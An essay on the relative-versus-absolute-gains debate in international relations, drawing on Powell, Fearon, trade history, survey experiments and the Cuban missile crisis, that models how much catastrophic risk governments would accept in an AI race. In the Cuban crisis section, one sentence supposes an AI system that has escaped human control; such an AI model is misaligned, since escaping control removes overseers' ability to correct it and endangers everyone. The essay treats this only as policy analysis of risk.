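The shorthand can mislead even if the cost of fighting stays the same. When that cost is 2, a lead of 1 does no harm, so the state acts as if *k* were zero. A lead of 2 makes it act as if *k* were 3. An analyst who saw the state accept several slightly unequal deals might conclude that it cared only about absolute gains, and be surprised when it refused a more unequal one. For the same reason, a government's tolerance of a rival's small lead in a technology is weak evidence of how it would react to a large one.

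Preferences over outcomes differ from preferences over actions. The state in the example always prefers more for itself, which is a preference over outcomes. Whether it wants to sign the deal is a preference over actions, which depends on what it expects its rival to do. If it refuses, an observer might mistakenly infer that it dislikes seeing its rival get richer.

Powell suggested that the prisoner's dilemma may have encouraged scholars to confuse what states want with what they do. Defecting is always better in a single round of that game, so knowing what a player wants is enough to predict what it will do. In the stag hunt, a hunter's choice also depends on what they expect the other hunter to do.

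He also warned against pushing the distinction too hard, because an outcome in one game may be a policy choice in a larger one. If trade were the whole game, the trade deal's 3 and 5 would be the final result, and the state would be satisfied with its 3. In a larger game that includes a possible war, signing the deal is only an early move.

### What else might make a state mind the gap?

In Grieco and colleagues' 1993 exchange, Grieco objected to Powell's work on the grounds that factors other than the threat of force can make a state sensitive to relative gains. Powell responded by discussing how different assumptions about preferences and constraints help scholars. He and Snidal both presented their work as part of a context-sensitive theory that draws on realism and neoliberalism.

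Grieco was surely right that a model with one source of concern is incomplete, but one of the missing sources, uncertainty about the future, works through the same calculation. Suppose fighting costs 6 today, but the state thinks there is some chance, *q*, that it will cost only 2 by the time the rival can use its lead. The deal is then worth 7*q* + 13(1 − *q*), and the state refuses it if *q* is above one-sixth. A government may therefore refuse to let a rival get ahead even though it thinks war will probably remain too costly. The state also has to allow for the possibility that the rival will misjudge the cost.

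The model also applies to pressure short of war. Suppose a rival could cut off an essential supply with little harm to itself, and could use this threat to extract a concession worth 2. The deal would then leave the state with 3 + 8 = 11, less than the 12 it gets without a deal, however destructive a war would be. The danger depends on how much the rival would lose by using the means it would actually choose. So even if war between two countries has become unthinkable, one may still have reason to fear the other's lead.

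A state that cares about status, however, with an intrinsic *k* above one-half, still refuses the deal when fighting costs 6, even though it knows the rival will never attack. No further increase in the cost of fighting will make it accept.

A government that still minds a rival's gains after becoming safer may care about status, or it may doubt that its new protection will last. Its reaction is therefore good evidence of its motives only when it clearly believes the protection is reliable, and such cases are probably uncommon.

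### What changes when states can arm?

So far, only the rival has armed, using its extra gain. Suppose the other state can arm too. If fighting costs 3, an attack with a 0.7 chance of winning is worth 11 to the rival, so the state would refuse the deal if it couldn't arm. But it could spend half a unit of its gain on its army and lower the rival's chance of winning to 0.65. An attack would then be worth 10 to the rival, no more than peace. The state would end up with 3 − 0.5 + 10 = 12.5, slightly more than it gets without the deal.

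Arming can therefore rescue a deal if the rival does not respond, but rivals often do. Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, modeled two states that repeatedly choose how much to arm and whether to attack. The "costs of anarchy" are what states lose, including what they spend on arms, because nobody can enforce agreements between them. His central point is that arming to deter an attack makes peace less attractive to the state that arms. Its rival then has more reason to fear an attack, so it arms too, which makes peace less attractive to the rival as well.

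The worked example can show this feedback loop. Suppose each state must spend 3 of its share of the future on arms for as long as the other remains a threat, and that a war would end the need for them. Peace is then worth 10 − 3 = 7 to each. If fighting costs 2, an attack at even odds is still worth 8, so both states prefer attacking to peace, even though neither has gained on the other.

Arming also changes which gains are dangerous. When fighting cost 6, the rival had no reason to attack at odds of 0.7, because it expected 8 from war and 10 from peace. If arming lowers the value of peace to 7, attacking becomes worthwhile. The state then expects 0.3 × 20 − 6 = 0 from the war, so the deal is worth 3 to it, compared with 2 + 7 = 9 without the deal. It refuses a deal that it would have accepted if both sides had been lightly armed. In this example, for each extra unit the rival must spend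 on arms, fighting must cost one more unit for the deal to be safe.

This makes Powell's condition harder to apply. A rival's gains may be dangerous even when the cost of war is high, because an arms race may have made peace costly too. The condition depends on how much worse war would be than the peace the two countries actually have.

In the usual account of the security dilemma, two states that are content with their borders end up in conflict because neither can be sure the other is content. If Fearon is right, his feedback loop can lead two governments to waste a great deal on arms even when they understand each other's aims perfectly. Reassuring each other about their intentions would then be less useful than changing what each could gain by attacking.

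States in Powell's model can cooperate by limiting their military competition, but only within a "war constraint", which roughly means that peace must remain better than war for each side. This might limit disarmament, as the worked example illustrates. Suppose that fighting costs 6 and that a state's chance of winning equals its share of all arms. If each state spends 1 on arms, one that secretly spends 1 more has a two-thirds chance of winning. After it pays for the war and the extra arms, its attack is worth about 6.3, less than the 9 it gets from peace. If each spends only 0.2, secretly spending 1 more raises a state's chance of winning to about 0.86 and makes its attack worth about 10.1, slightly more than the 9.8 from peace. Very low limits may thus be less stable than moderate ones, unless each side can detect a build-up in time.

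In Fearon's model, arms also influence how states settle a set of disputed issues without war, so the better-armed state can expect to get more of what it wants. This is another way a rival's gain can hurt. Suppose the two states divide 8 of the 20 units according to their chances of winning a war, and the remaining 12 equally. If the rival's chance of winning is 0.7, it gets 5.6 of the 8 instead of 4, so the other state loses 1.6. The deal then leaves that state with 3 + 8.4 = 11.4, so it refuses, even if war is far too expensive for either side to start. If only 4 of the 20 units were in dispute, it would lose just 0.8 and would accept.

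When arms affect the disputed issues and both sides choose their arms at the same time, Fearon finds that a state tends to arm more if the other comes to value territory more. A well-armed country may therefore have little interest in conquest itself. He compares this to David Lake's argument that democracies can be "powerful pacifists", with strong armed forces but little desire for territory, although Lake's mechanism was different.

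Trager (2024) extends Fearon's analysis in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*. Trager starts with a single encounter in which the level of arms and the cost of war are fixed, then lets the encounter repeat without end and the states choose their arms. Trager also examines states that put extra weight on the present.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, patience helped states to cooperate, because a patient state minds losing future goodwill. But when victory can remove a rival permanently, patience can also make a state more willing to attack, because the losses from fighting come soon, while the state enjoys the territory it wins and the money it saves on arms for years afterwards. The futures worth 20 and 40 in the earlier comparison could belong to two governments that face the same prospects, with the second caring more about later years. If the chance of winning is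 0.7 and the cost of fighting is 6, only the more patient government attacks.

### Does bargaining make the old dispute pointless?

*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* treats the subject as a bargaining problem, which leads Miller to see gains as nearly zero-sum. He imagines two states dividing a dollar, which could represent territory or market access, and he thinks any good important enough to fight over can be divided this way. He follows Wagner, who also dismissed the dispute between the schools because nobody can test an "approach" against evidence.

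The future worth 20 in the worked example is such a dollar, but war would destroy part of it. If each side loses 2 units by fighting, only 16 of the 20 remain, and if each loses 6, only 8 remain. The two sides therefore have a common interest in finding a division that both prefer to fighting.

When fighting costs 2 and the rival's chance of winning is 0.7, the rival expects 12 from war and the other state expects 4. The state could avoid war by giving up 2 of its 10 units, which would leave the rival with 12 and the state with 8. But the original deal is still bad for the state, which would end up with 3 + 8 = 11, against 12 without the deal. The state would keep 8 at best, because a stronger rival might demand more. A government can therefore have good reason to resist a rival's lead even if it is confident that there will never be a war.

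Bargaining saves some deals. If fighting costs 3.5, an attack is worth 10.5 to the rival, and the state can prevent the attack by conceding half a unit. The state then gets 3 + 9.5 = 12.5, so it accepts the trade deal. If it couldn't make this concession, it would have expected an attack and refused the deal.

The rival could also share its gains at the start. If fighting costs 2 and the rival hands over half a unit today, the two get 3.5 and 4.5. The lead shrinks to 1, which is safe according to the table, and both do better than without a deal. The state doesn't have to trust a promise, because it gets the payment before the rival has an advantage. But this works only if the payment reduces the rival's power. If the advantage came from something the rival had learned, handing over money would leave its chance of winning at 0.7. The state might still accept a large enough payment, but it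 would be less secure in exchange for the money.

Miller also complains that realists never explained how an absolute gain later turns into a relative one, or why it always must, and that neither school worked out what commitment problems look like in international politics. A commitment problem arises when a state cannot bind itself now to do something that it will later have reason not to do. These criticisms seem fair to much of the older debate, but they are much less damaging to Powell, whose model shows how and when one state's gain becomes another's loss. In the example, the deal fails because of a commitment problem, as the rival can't credibly promise to leave the later division alone.

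The bargaining critique gives a good reason to stop asking whether states by nature pursue relative or absolute gains. Even governments that want only to do well for themselves have to decide whether a rival's gain will leave them worse off in a later bargain.

### When the state cannot refuse

A state often cannot veto a rival's growth the way it can veto a trade deal. Suppose there is no deal, and the rival is about to raise its chance of winning a war to 0.7 by its own efforts. If fighting reduces payoffs by 2, the state would get 4 by waiting to be attacked, 8 by striking first while the odds are even, or at best 8 by waiting and making concessions. If it could keep up with the rival, it would keep its full 10, so it would give up as much as 2 to do so. It would give up as much as 6 only if it expected to be attacked and could not strike first.

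If fighting takes 6 from each side's payoff, an attack is worth only 8 to the rival, even with a 0.7 chance of winning. The state gets 10 if it does nothing and only 4 if it strikes first, so it has no reason to strike or to spend anything on keeping up. This doesn't hold if arms also affect how disputed issues are settled, as in Fearon's model, because the state could then lose something without a war.

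A race to build advanced AI is closer to this case than to the trade deal, because a country can pull ahead without its rival's consent. A rival that tries to keep up would then take on any extra risk of disaster that comes from moving faster. On Powell's account, how much of that risk is worth taking depends partly on whether a lead in AI would let a country coerce its rival at little loss to itself.

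## Have governments given up gains of their own to limit a rival's?

Governments have sometimes given up trade to hold a rival back. In 1949 the United States and its allies set up a committee, CoCom, to keep weapons and advanced technology from the Soviet bloc, and Western firms lost sales as a result. The allies argued for decades over which goods to ban. Western European governments, whose countries had more trade with the bloc to lose, generally wanted a shorter list than the United States did, so they were evidently weighing the Soviet gain against their own loss.

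However, neorealists and neoliberals would both expect a state to deny military technology to an enemy. A better test of their dispute is whether governments turn down profitable deals with countries they do not expect to fight.

### Disputes between allies

Grieco looked for such a case in the Tokyo Round, the trade negotiations of 1973–79. The participants agreed codes on non-tariff barriers to trade, such as subsidies, product standards and rules on what governments buy. In his 1990 book *Cooperation among Nations*, he studied how the United States and the European Community applied the codes in the 1980s. This was a hard test for realism because the two were close partners who expected to go on trading indefinitely.

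Some codes, such as the one on customs valuation, worked fairly well, but those on government purchasing and product standards ran into trouble. Grieco argued that the Community's worry that American firms would gain more than European ones explained this better than fear of cheating did. For example, the Community resisted extending the purchasing code to telecommunications equipment, in which American firms were strong. But Europe's state telephone monopolies bought mostly from national suppliers, which stood to lose orders if bidding were open. Lobbying by those suppliers could have led the Community to resist even if it did not care what the Americans gained.

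In 1991 the political scientist Michael Mastanduno examined three American disputes with Japan, whose industrial policy many Americans then saw as a threat.

| Dispute | What the American government did | What this put at risk |
|---|---|---|
| FSX fighter aircraft | Reopened an agreement on joint development in 1989, sought a guaranteed share of the work and withheld some software | The project itself, and an ally's goodwill |
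| Satellites | Threatened trade sanctions until Japan opened government purchasing in 1990 | Some goodwill, in return for new sales |
| High-definition television | Declined the industry's request for over a billion dollars of support | A possible place in a new industry |

Mastanduno saw "clear signs of relative gains-seeking behavior" in American policymaking (quoted in Yeung and Quek, *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War*, 2022). But concern about relative gains did not always determine policy. In the television case, some officials and members of Congress worried about Japan's lead, but the White House objected on principle to the government choosing which industries to support, and its view prevailed.

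The three disputes are also weak evidence of sacrifice. In the satellite case, the United States demanded something that would make its own firms richer, which a government concerned only with absolute gains would also have wanted. The FSX case is stronger evidence, since Washington risked a deal to limit what Japan learned.

### One act, several motives

When several explanations predict the same evidence, researchers cannot tell from that evidence which one is correct. Liberman (1996) argued in *Trading with the Enemy* that earlier studies had exaggerated concern for relative gains by failing to separate policies meant to increase security from policies meant to increase prosperity.

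Prosperity can be a motive for limiting a rival's gains, because costs in industries such as aircraft fall with experience, so the firm that sells the most today may keep its lead. Suppose a joint fighter project is worth 3 to a government now, but the partner's firms will later use what they learn to take 5 from the government's own firms. The government gives up nothing on balance by refusing the project, so it would refuse even if it cared only about absolute gains.

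Lobbying, fear of coercion and a desire for status could each lead to the same refusal. The motives do differ in what else they predict:

| Motive | Where the government should be most restrictive |
|---|---|
| National prosperity | Industries in which an early lead brings lasting profits, whoever the rival is |
| Lobbying by industry | Industries that are well organized, including ones like textiles with little strategic value |
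| Fear of later coercion | Goods with military uses or few substitutes, and countries that might exploit them |
| Status | Contests that the world is watching, even if the lead has no other use |

The software that Washington withheld from the FSX had military uses, but the aircraft was for the air force of an ally, Japan. American critics of the deal worried a lot about Japanese competition in civil aviation, so economic concerns and lobbying probably explain more of the decision to withhold the software than fear of a Japanese attack does.

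Some Americans did make a security argument about Japan. Borrus and Zysman (1991) warned in *Industrial Competitiveness and American National Security* that relative economic decline and failing technological leadership would soon undermine American power. This concern is instrumental, although it does not depend on expecting a war with Japan. Mastanduno's *Economics and Security in Statecraft and Scholarship* cites Albert Hirschman's 1945 remark that a modern Machiavelli would need long sections on quotas, exchange controls and investment.

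*International Power* (2025), a working paper on trade and coercion, measures economic leverage by comparing how much two countries depend on imports from each other. Dependence counts for more when the imports are hard to replace. A government that restricts imports from a dominant supplier may therefore be protecting its ability to refuse that supplier's demands, although domestic producers would welcome the restriction too.

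The race to the moon is a better candidate for a case of competing for status. In a recorded meeting in November 1962, Kennedy told the head of NASA that he was "not that interested in space" and that the programme should be tied to reaching the moon before the Russians. The Apollo programme cost about $25 billion. But Kennedy also hoped that winning would impress other countries and draw them towards the American side, so even here the lead wasn't valued purely for its own sake.

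### Do countries trade less with those they fear?

Trade makes both partners richer, so each has more to spend on its armed forces. Joanne Gowa pointed out in 1989 that a government should welcome this effect in an ally and worry about it in an adversary. If governments act on that worry, allies should trade more with each other than adversaries do.

In 1993 Gowa and Edward Mansfield studied trade between major powers from 1905 to 1985 and found that allies traded more with each other, by a large and statistically significant margin. The effect was stronger when two superpowers dominated the world than when there were several great powers. Gowa argued that allies are less likely to change sides when there are only two, so their gains are less likely to end up helping an enemy.

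Later results were less consistent. James Morrow, Randolph Siverson and Tressa Tabares studied major powers from 1907 to 1990 with a gravity model, which predicts trade from the size of two economies and the distance between them. According to a summary by Poliscidata, a teaching site, they found that pairs of democracies and countries with similar interests traded more, but that alliances did not have the effect they expected. *Defense Pacts and International Trade* offers an explanation for the inconsistency. Many alliances promise only neutrality, non-aggression or consultation, and an ally's extra strength protects a state only if the ally has promised to fight for it. On this argument, only defence pacts among alliances should increase trade.

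If that is right, it supports instrumental concern, because a state that simply disliked being behind would have little reason to care about the wording of a treaty. But countries that promise to defend each other also tend to like each other and agree on much else, and some sign the treaty because they already trade. Trade figures also don't show how much income a government gave up, since private firms decide most cross-border trade.

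War ought to reduce trade the most, because the enemy can turn its gains into weapons and use them at once. *Sleeping with the Enemy* compares trade before, during and after wars for seven pairs of states since 1870, and finds that war had no significant effect on trade in most cases. But a real drop can fail to reach statistical significance in so small a sample. Reuven Glick and Alan Taylor, using data on far more countries, reported in 2010 that war caused large and lasting falls in trade between the countries at war. Still, it is odd on a simple realist view that enemies trade at all.

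*Trade in War* explains this by arguing that a state bans trade in a product only if the enemy could quickly turn it into an advantage on the battlefield and the state would lose little revenue from the ban. If the enemy would need longer than the war is likely to last, the trade is harmless for now. If the revenue is large, the state keeps trading because it needs the money for its own long-term security. A government following this rule cares about a rival's gain only as far as the rival can use it, which is close to Powell's view of when a larger gain is dangerous.

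Liberman studied two rivalries that had not yet become wars, Britain's with Germany before 1914 and America's with Japan before 1941. He concluded that relative economic gains mattered little in either. Britain kept its markets open to Germany while Germany built a fleet to challenge Britain's. The United States continued to sell oil to Japan until the summer of 1941, years after Japan had invaded China.

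One of his reasons was that a state can rarely make itself safer by cutting trade when there are several great powers. Another was that economic conflict can make a threat worse. American leaders feared that an oil embargo would provoke Japan, which attacked Pearl Harbor about four months after the oil stopped. A government may therefore keep trading with a rival even if it minds the rival's gains very much.

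Liberman also predicted that security fears about relative gains would not hinder economic cooperation after the Cold War. American controls on exporting advanced chips to China suggest he was too confident. But he expected a world of several great powers, and his argument is weaker where two countries are far ahead of the rest.

### What people choose in experiments

In a survey experiment, researchers can change one fact about a deal and hold the others fixed, which they can't do with historical cases. The political scientist David Rousseau asked students at four American universities, and separately members of the public in Virginia, about a trade agreement that would bring small gains to the United States and major gains to a partner country, which he varied at random. Yeung and Quek report that people were more likely to support the agreement if the partner was Russia or Canada than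 if it was China or Japan.

Economic rivalry explains this ranking better than fear of attack does, since Japan was an ally and Russia had thousands of nuclear weapons. But Rousseau changed the partner and not the size of its gain, so we can't tell from this question whether people disliked the gap or the country. Rousseau's *Motivations for Choice* (2002) found across his experiments that concern for relative gains varied with a person's beliefs, the opponent and the situation. Some people pursued relative gains when there were gains to divide but absolute gains when they faced losses. If governments did the same, they would be more willing to cooperate against a shared disaster than over trade, though the analogy between people and governments is weak evidence.

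In a 2001 experiment, Richard Herrmann, Philip Tetlock and Matthew Diascro used twelve scenarios that varied who gained more and whether the partner was an ally or an enemy, and rich or poor. A sizable share of Americans reasoned like neorealists. They supported trade restrictions most strongly when the United States fell behind a rich enemy.

Mutz and Kim (2017), in *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, ran a larger test on a representative sample of 2,350 Americans in December 2013. Each person read about a trade policy under which the United States gained jobs and its partner lost them, the reverse happened, or both gained. Average support was 69% higher when the United States gained. Only 22% favoured a policy under which one American lost a job and 1,000 foreigners got one.

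People cared much less about the effect on the partner country once American jobs were safe. Average support for the policy that helped both countries and the one that hurt the partner differed by only 0.04 on a four-point scale, a gap that chance could easily produce. Political scientists Diana Mutz and Amber Lee later got the same result for Americans, while Canadians preferred that both countries gain, according to Political Science Now's *In New APSR Article, Political Scientists Ask*.

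Mutz and Kim did find a minority who preferred that the partner lose. These people saw trade as zero-sum or scored high on social dominance orientation, a preference for hierarchy between groups. The paper's abstract makes the preference sound more general than the full-sample result supports. Mutz and Kim compare the attitude to a folk tale in which God offers a peasant any wish, on condition that his neighbour gets double, and the peasant asks to lose an eye. In the experiment, however, American gains were the same under both policies, so it measured whether respondents wanted the partner to lose but not how much they would give up to make that happen.

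Yeung and Quek came closer to measuring how much people would give up to limit a rival's gains. In August 2018, during the trade war between the United States and China, they surveyed 1,733 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. One group read about removing import limits, which would benefit both the United States and a trading partner. The other read about imposing limits, which would benefit Americans and hurt the partner. Some people in the first group were also told that the partner would gain more than Americans, and some in the second that the partner would lose more than Americans gained. The table gives average support from 0 (strongly oppose) to 6 (strongly favour), first without this extra information and then with it.

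| Policy and extra information | Partner is China | Partner is "Country X" |
|---|---|---|
| Remove limits; partner gains more | 4.40 → 3.69 | 4.89 → 4.59 |
| Impose limits; partner loses more than Americans gain | 3.39 → 2.82 | 3.38 → 2.58 |

Anyone who opposed removing the limits because China would gain more was giving up an American gain. The share who supported the policy fell by about 11 percentage points, so some people were willing to do this, but average support stayed above the midpoint. The drop was smaller for the unnamed Country X and could have been due to chance. The two drops differ by 0.42, only about 1.6 times the standard error of the difference, so the experiment does not firmly establish that people treat China differently.

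People's support for import limits fell when the limits hurt the trading partner more, even when the partner was China. If people had wanted the largest possible lead, their support would have risen. Yeung and Quek think this explains why Mutz and Kim found no overall effect, since a desire to get ahead and a reluctance to harm foreigners could have cancelled each other out.

People may also reject an unequal deal because they think it is unfair. *The Politics of Trade*, a review of Mutz's book *Winners and Losers*, cites work in which Ryan Brutger and Brian Rathbun interpret similar results this way. A person who thinks that equal partners should get equal shares will object when China gains more, even if they don't fear China or want to beat it.

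### How far the public can stand in for governments

These experiments are only indirect evidence about governments. According to *The Politics of Trade*, Mutz concluded that there was not yet compelling evidence linking views on trade to votes. If voters rarely punish a government over trade, its trade policy need not follow their preferences. Unlike participants in the experiments, officials also see intelligence reports, hear from lobbyists and face the consequences of a failed negotiation.

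Leaders may still think much as other people do. Joshua Kertzer compared experiments run on both political elites and the public, and reported in 2022 that the two groups usually reacted similarly. So the surveys are some evidence of how a president might feel on hearing that China will gain more. They are much weaker evidence of what the government will do, and weaker still for nuclear war or AI, where the possible losses are far larger than a few thousand jobs.

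### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962, American aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. Kennedy imposed a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles. His adviser Theodore Sorensen later wrote that Kennedy had put the odds of the Soviets going to war at "somewhere between one out of three and even". The figure is Sorensen's recollection, and Kennedy may not have meant that such a war would necessarily become nuclear. But he clearly believed he was running a serious risk of disaster for both countries.

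Kennedy's advisers disagreed about how much the Soviet missiles in Cuba changed the strategic balance. On the first day of the crisis, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said that the military chiefs thought the missiles changed it substantially, but that he thought they did "not at all". By his later count, the United States had roughly 5,000 strategic warheads to the Soviet Union's 300, and missiles based in the Soviet Union could already reach American cities. Raymond Garthoff, a State Department analyst, argued during the crisis that the Cuban bases would add significantly to the force the Soviets could use in a first strike. Both men could be right, because the missiles could greatly enlarge the small Soviet force without making a Soviet attack any less suicidal.

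If McNamara was right, the risk looks hard to justify by America's own gains and losses. If leaving the missiles in Cuba had carried no risk of war, accepting a one-in-three chance of war to remove them would have been worthwhile only if their presence was at least a third as bad as war.

Kennedy did not think giving way was safe, however. He expected the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to press him next over West Berlin, which could also lead to war. If he had put the chance of war at one in four after giving way, resisting would have raised it by only one-twelfth, to one in three. Resisting would then have been the better choice if leaving the missiles in place was more than a twelfth as bad as war, apart from the danger over Berlin. These numbers are illustrative, but even for a leader who does not value position for its own sake, the choice depends heavily on what he thinks will happen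 if he backs down.

Kennedy's own explanation doesn't settle which motive he acted on. He said that December that the missiles would have "politically changed the balance of power", and that appearances contribute to reality. Looking weak might have encouraged Khrushchev or frightened America's allies, which would be an instrumental reason to resist. It might also have hurt simply because it was humiliating. Kennedy had also publicly warned in September that he would not tolerate offensive missiles in Cuba, and congressional elections were due in November. McNamara told his colleagues that he saw the problem as a domestic political one.

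Khrushchev took a comparable gamble when he sent missiles to Cuba. In his memoirs he said his main reason was to defend Cuba, but added that the missiles would have equalized the balance of power. The Soviet Union was far behind the United States in nuclear weapons, so he had reason to fear American coercion as well as to resent his inferior position.

Once the danger of the Cuban Missile Crisis was plain, Kennedy and Khrushchev each gave up some strategic position to reduce it. Kennedy chose a blockade over the air strikes his military chiefs wanted, and pledged not to invade Cuba. Khrushchev withdrew the missiles. Each leader could lower the risk by making a concession that the other would see, but such concessions would not lower the risk from an AI system that had already escaped human control.

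Kennedy also agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey, on condition that the Soviets kept this part of the deal secret. The missiles were obsolete, so he gave up little military strength, but he cared a great deal about hiding the trade. He could have wanted secrecy because he valued standing for its own sake, because he feared that allies would stop trusting American promises, or because he faced elections ten days later.

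## How much AI risk does a government accept under each way of counting gains?

A government that cares only about its own country's gains should run a risky AI programme if the expected benefit exceeds the expected loss. Let *b* be what the country gains if the programme succeeds, *L* what it loses in a catastrophe, and *p* the probability of catastrophe. The programme is worth running if (1 − *p*)*b* is greater than *pL*, so the largest acceptable risk is

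*p* = *b*/(*b* + *L*)

If a catastrophe would be a hundred times as bad as success would be good, the highest risk of catastrophe a government would accept is 1/101, or about 1%. This calculation assumes that a government that declines the programme keeps what it has.

### One decision-maker and no rival

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) tried to compare the size of AI's possible benefit with the loss. He imagined a single planner deciding for everyone whether to adopt an AI that raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but might kill everyone at the start. He assumed that a year of life is worth about six times what an average American consumes in a year.

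The risk the planner accepts depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with a coefficient, γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, without limit, but when γ is 2 or more, well-being has a ceiling. The table gives the largest extinction risk the planner would accept.

| γ | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
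|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Jones finds it unappealing that a planner would accept almost any risk for unlimited consumption, and notes that much of economics assumes γ above 1. A planner with γ in that range is cautious, because people in rich countries already live well and extinction would take away everything they have. The planner accepts more risk if AI also lengthens lives, because extra years do not lose their value as extra consumption does.

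The total risk a planner accepts can also change abruptly with the annual risk. In a simpler version of the model, AI adds a 1% risk of extinction for each year of use. A planner with a γ of 1 then uses it for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for a 55-fold rise in consumption. If the risk is 2% a year, the same planner shuts the AI down immediately.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a risk that builds up gradually. A planner whose coefficient is above 1 tolerates very little risk, however much AI speeds up growth, while one whose coefficient is 1 or less tolerates far more.

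Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. He acknowledges that many people would consider the first much worse, and the acceptable risks would be smaller under that view. He also leaves out the option of waiting until the technology is safer.

A follow-up, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), compares the cost of reducing the danger with the value of the lives it would protect. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. The paper finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios it considers, even with no weight on future generations. In an interview for Stanford's business school (Gilson, 2026), Jones said that the best level of spending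 averaged just over 8% of GDP across ten million simulations. In about a third of them, the best level was zero, because the risk was negligible or the spending would not have worked.

A government that counts only its own people's gains therefore has good reason to refuse a substantial risk of extinction, unless it expects AI to lengthen their lives dramatically. But Jones's planner has no rival who might build the AI instead.

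### Adding the rival's position

Now let the government also care about the gap between its own payoff, *v*, and its rival's, *w*. Grieco's formula, rearranged, gives the value of an outcome as

U = *v* + *k*(*v* − *w*)

If the programme succeeds, the state gains *b* and moves ahead of its rival by *g*, so success is worth *b* + *kg*. In a shared catastrophe both states lose *L* and neither is ahead, so the catastrophe is worth −*L* however large *k* is. The largest acceptable risk becomes

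*p* = (*b* + *kg*)/(*b* + *kg* + *L*)

A state that cares about relative gains therefore sees a larger benefit in success but no greater harm in catastrophe. In the table, the state gains 1 from success and its rival loses 1, which opens a gap of 2. In a catastrophe each loses 100, which opens no gap.

| *k* | Value of success | Largest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 3 | 2.9% |
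| 5 | 11 | 9.9% |
| 9 | 19 | 16% |

A government with a *k* of 9 would give up 9 units to make its rival lose slightly more than 10, and few real governments seem that spiteful. A *k* of 1 is easier to imagine, and it triples the acceptable risk, though only to 2.9%.

The same concern about relative gains raises the acceptable risk by more when success is worth more. Jones's planner with a γ of 2 accepts a 4.9% risk, which implies that success is worth about 5 if extinction is a loss of 100. If success also put a state ahead by twice its own gain, a *k* of 1 would raise the acceptable risk from 4.9% to about 13%.

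A government may also gain a lead over its rival before AI brings much wealth. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that the economy depends on many "weak links", tasks that hold back everything else until someone automates them too. This delays the large gains, but the dangers may come sooner, since an AI that is superhuman at software engineering could do great damage by hacking a financial system. A government might see the same ability as an early advantage over its rival. If it is impatient, it would then give less weight to the distant wealth but almost full weight to the lead.

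A government that doesn't care about the gap can still accept too much risk from the world's point of view. In the example above, success only moves one unit from one country to the other, so a planner who cared equally about both would accept no risk of catastrophe for it. A government with a *k* of zero accepts a 1% risk because it ignores its rival's losses. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a similar point about two states that each fully count their own losses from ruin. They still deploy AI too early, because each counts only half of the total loss.

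Fear can also raise the acceptable risk as much as an extreme desire to be ahead. Suppose a government with a *k* of zero believes that if it declines the programme, there is a 50% chance its rival will build the AI safely and impose a loss of 30 on it. Declining then carries an expected loss of 15. If the government's own programme would remove this danger, the largest risk it should accept is (1 + 15)/101, or about 16%, the same as for the government with a *k* of 9.

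### When both states can race

The numbers in this two-state game are invented for illustration. Each state chooses to race or to pause. A state that wins without a catastrophe gets 1, and the loser, which the winner then dominates, gets −30. In a catastrophe, each state gets −100. If only one state races, the chance of catastrophe is 10%, and otherwise that state wins. If both race, the chance of catastrophe is 20%, and otherwise each is equally likely to win. The table gives the expected value to the state choosing between the rows.

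| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0 | −37 − 27.9*k* |
| **Race** | 27.9*k* − 9.1 | −31.6 |

A state that races alone has a 10% chance of losing 100 and a 90% chance of both gaining 1 and finishing 31 ahead. Its expected payoff is −10 + 0.9(1 + 31*k*), which equals 27.9*k* − 9.1. When both states race, *k* drops out because each is as likely to finish ahead as behind.

When *k* is zero, the game is a stag hunt. A state prefers to pause if its rival pauses, since 0 is better than −9.1, but to race if its rival races, since −31.6 is better than −37. Joining the race raises the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 20% but cuts the state's chance of being dominated from 90% to 40%. That trade is worth making only if the loss from being dominated is greater than 19.2, and with a smaller loss the state pauses even if its rival races.

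*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that rivalry can make actors more willing to risk extinction than to accept defeat. A government that merely fears defeat can also take that risk, but only if racing gives it a fair chance of avoiding defeat. If it had less than about a 28% chance of winning a race that ended safely, it would do better to pause, even if domination counted as a loss of 30.

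As *k* rises, a state needs more confidence that its rival will pause before it will pause too.

| *k* | Confidence needed that the rival will pause |
|---|---|
| 0 | 37% |
| 0.1 | 56% |
| 0.2 | 76% |
| 0.3 | 95% |
| Above 0.33 | No confidence is enough |

Above about 0.33, racing alone is better than a joint pause, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Snidal's reassurance about games that do not start as prisoner's dilemmas is weaker here, because the winner gains only 1 but finishes 31 ahead of the rival it dominates. In a contest over ordinary trade, the winner's lead would usually be much closer in size to its gain.

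*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a prisoner's dilemma in a different way. It defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus a coefficient, ψ, times its rival's capability. If one country pauses while the other continues, the pausing country's security falls, so both race and cut back on safety.

However, this formula contains no term for catastrophe, so we cannot use it to judge whether concern for position outweighs fear of disaster. A country that maximised it would race even if ψ were zero, to increase its own capability. If ψ were below 1, both countries would prefer a mutual race to a mutual pause, which is Deadlock rather than a prisoner's dilemma. The paper justifies leaving out catastrophe on the grounds that the danger of domination is immediate while the danger of misaligned AI lies in the future. Some governments may well think this way, but their mistake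 would then be short-sightedness.

### Racing against a rival that has stopped

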